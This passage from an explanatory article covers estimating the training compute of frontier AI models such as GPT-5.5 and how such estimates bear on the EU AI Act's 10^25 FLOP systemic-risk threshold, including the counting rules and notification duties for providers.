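GPT-5's training compute is harder to estimate from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, which it estimates can replace roughly nine tenths of pretraining compute at the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the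 new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. An estimate calibrated on models of the older type would overstate the new model's compute about ninefold, a far larger error than most of those caused by overtraining.

Post-training also affects step 2. OpenAI and its competitors have since scaled up reinforcement learning, so a figure for total training compute may include a large share that didn't go to pretraining. If half of C went to reinforcement learning, D = C/(6N) gives twice the true number of pretraining tokens.

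### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 without giving its size or compute. The only public figure for its training data comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which the AI Act requires. The form offers three brackets for the amount of text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, "More than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI also used over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. The summary says that some of the data was synthetic, including some generated by GPT-5.4. It also says that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so outsiders have no good reason to reuse a size or compute estimate for GPT-5 or GPT-5.4.

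Ten trillion tokens is only a lower limit on the size of the dataset, not counting repeats. The table below therefore also includes 40 trillion, the most in the open models compared earlier, and 150 trillion, the unconfirmed figure Patel had heard for one frontier model.

For size, Li's central estimate of 4.7 trillion total parameters means about 140 to 730 billion active ones, at the active shares of recent open models. Li's whole band, from 1.5 to 15 trillion, widens that to between 45 billion and 2.4 trillion. The table shows the calculated pretraining compute, with tokens per active parameter in brackets:

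| Active parameters | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 150 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 (220) | 1.1 × 10^25 (890) | 4.1 × 10^25 (3,300) |
| 140 billion | 8.4 × 10^24 (71) | 3.4 × 10^25 (290) | 1.3 × 10^26 (1,100) |
| 730 billion | 4.4 × 10^25 (14) | 1.8 × 10^26 (55) | 6.6 × 10^26 (210) |
| 2.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 (4) | 5.8 × 10^26 (17) | 2.2 × 10^27 (63) |

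Compute and the ratio each vary 800-fold across the table, and only the corners are easy to rule out. The bottom right corner is unlikely because it would tie up too many GPUs for too long. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, put OpenAI's stock at around 500,000 GPUs and thought that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take about five months to finish that run, and over ten months to finish the one in the bottom right corner. OpenAI's stock has presumably grown since, but Josh You thought that using even half of it for three months would be irresponsible, because the company also needs chips for customers and experiments. The bottom left corner is unlikely because four tokens per parameter would be a very expensive way to train and serve a popular model.

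A pretraining loss wouldn't be enough to settle the estimate, because outsiders have no scaling law for the code on which OpenAI measures that loss. Even with the right law, they would need to know how it applies to a mixture of experts, whose quality depends on both active and total parameters.

Even an exact compute figure would not be enough to determine the model's active size and token count. Suppose OpenAI announced that pretraining took 10^26 FLOP. With 140 billion active parameters, the model would have been trained on 119 trillion tokens, or 850 per parameter. With 730 billion, it would have been trained on 23 trillion, or 31 per parameter. Applying the Chinchilla rule would give a single size, 913 billion active parameters, and hide this 27-fold uncertainty in tokens per parameter. Outsiders therefore have a rough total size and a minimum dataset size for GPT-5.5, but its active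 size, token count, ratio of tokens to parameters and compute all remain undetermined.

### The European threshold

It is easier to judge whether a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP than to estimate how much compute it took. The AI Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk, and it requires their providers to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

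A dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches the threshold at 24 trillion tokens, or 340 per parameter. An outsider who knew only its size and applied the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would calculate 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one-seventeenth of the actual figure, and conclude that the model was far below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that this case is realistic. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, just 3% below the threshold, but the same rule applied to its 49 billion active parameters gives only 2.9 × 10^23.

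Parameter counts can also mislead in the opposite direction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula 6PD for some dense models, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Applying it to Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold. Using only its 32 billion active parameters gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

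A footnote in the guidelines allows the formula if the parameter count is much larger than one twelfth of the context length. This looks like a mistake, because the matching condition in Kaplan and colleagues' paper uses the model's width instead. Practically every language model has enough parameters to meet the footnote's condition, even one that uses much of its training compute on attention over long texts.

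### What counts towards the threshold

The European Commission requires providers to count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and other training before release, and for generating any synthetic data that isn't public, including data they discarded. Further training by the same provider counts toward the same model's total, so a series of updates can push it over the compute threshold after release. Providers can leave out the compute used for public synthetic data, evaluations, failed experiments, reward models and training a teacher model for distillation.

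Suppose a developer trains a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Half of those tokens are private synthetic data from another model with 100 billion active parameters. The developer kept half of that model's output, so it generated 20 trillion tokens to get the 10 trillion used in training. Generating them took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the trained model over the threshold.

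Epoch AI's count excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so it would put this model below the threshold even with perfect information. The omission is usually smaller than in this example, but Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

Because teachers are excluded, two ways of making a cheap model are counted differently. A lab that overtrains a small model must count the compute for every extra token, while a lab that distils a model of the same size and quality must count the student's own training but can leave out the teacher's, which may have taken many times as much compute.

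### What providers must tell the Commission

Providers have to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure in FLOP to two significant digits and explaining how they arrived at it. They may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. If the first estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring their compute and notify the Commission if their estimate later exceeds it.

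The notification doesn't have to include parameter or token counts. The Commission strongly advises providers to include both if they want to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. According to its FAQ, the AI Office can also ask for technical documentation on a model's architecture, training and computing resources. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

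The Commission therefore has little need for outside estimates of models that providers have declared. An estimate is more useful when a provider hasn't notified the Commission, which can then designate the model on its own initiative. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, covers the difficulty of verifying undeclared training runs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so compute estimates matter less in such cases.

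Such an estimate can depend heavily on one unknown, which for GPT-4o is the number of active parameters. If GPT-4o is a dense model with 200 billion parameters, its training passed the threshold after 8.3 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. With 25 billion active parameters, it would have needed 67 trillion. GPT-5.5 would reach the threshold with 10 trillion tokens if it has at least 167 billion active parameters, so it very probably exceeds the threshold, though the public figures don't prove it.

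Everyone outside the Commission still depends on outside estimates, including researchers who forecast how many models the rules will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For the largest training run of 2024, it uses Epoch AI's imputed 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. For the largest of 2023, it uses an estimate for Gemini Ultra that also relies partly on benchmarks. The forecast assumes that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if outsiders underestimated every model's compute by half, the forecast would reach any given count about six months late.

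The Commission can change the threshold, and forecasts like this one are relevant to whether it should. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and governments. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Under that rule, the median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But an outsider applying it would need good compute estimates for both the largest run and the model in question, and the developer of either may have published nothing.
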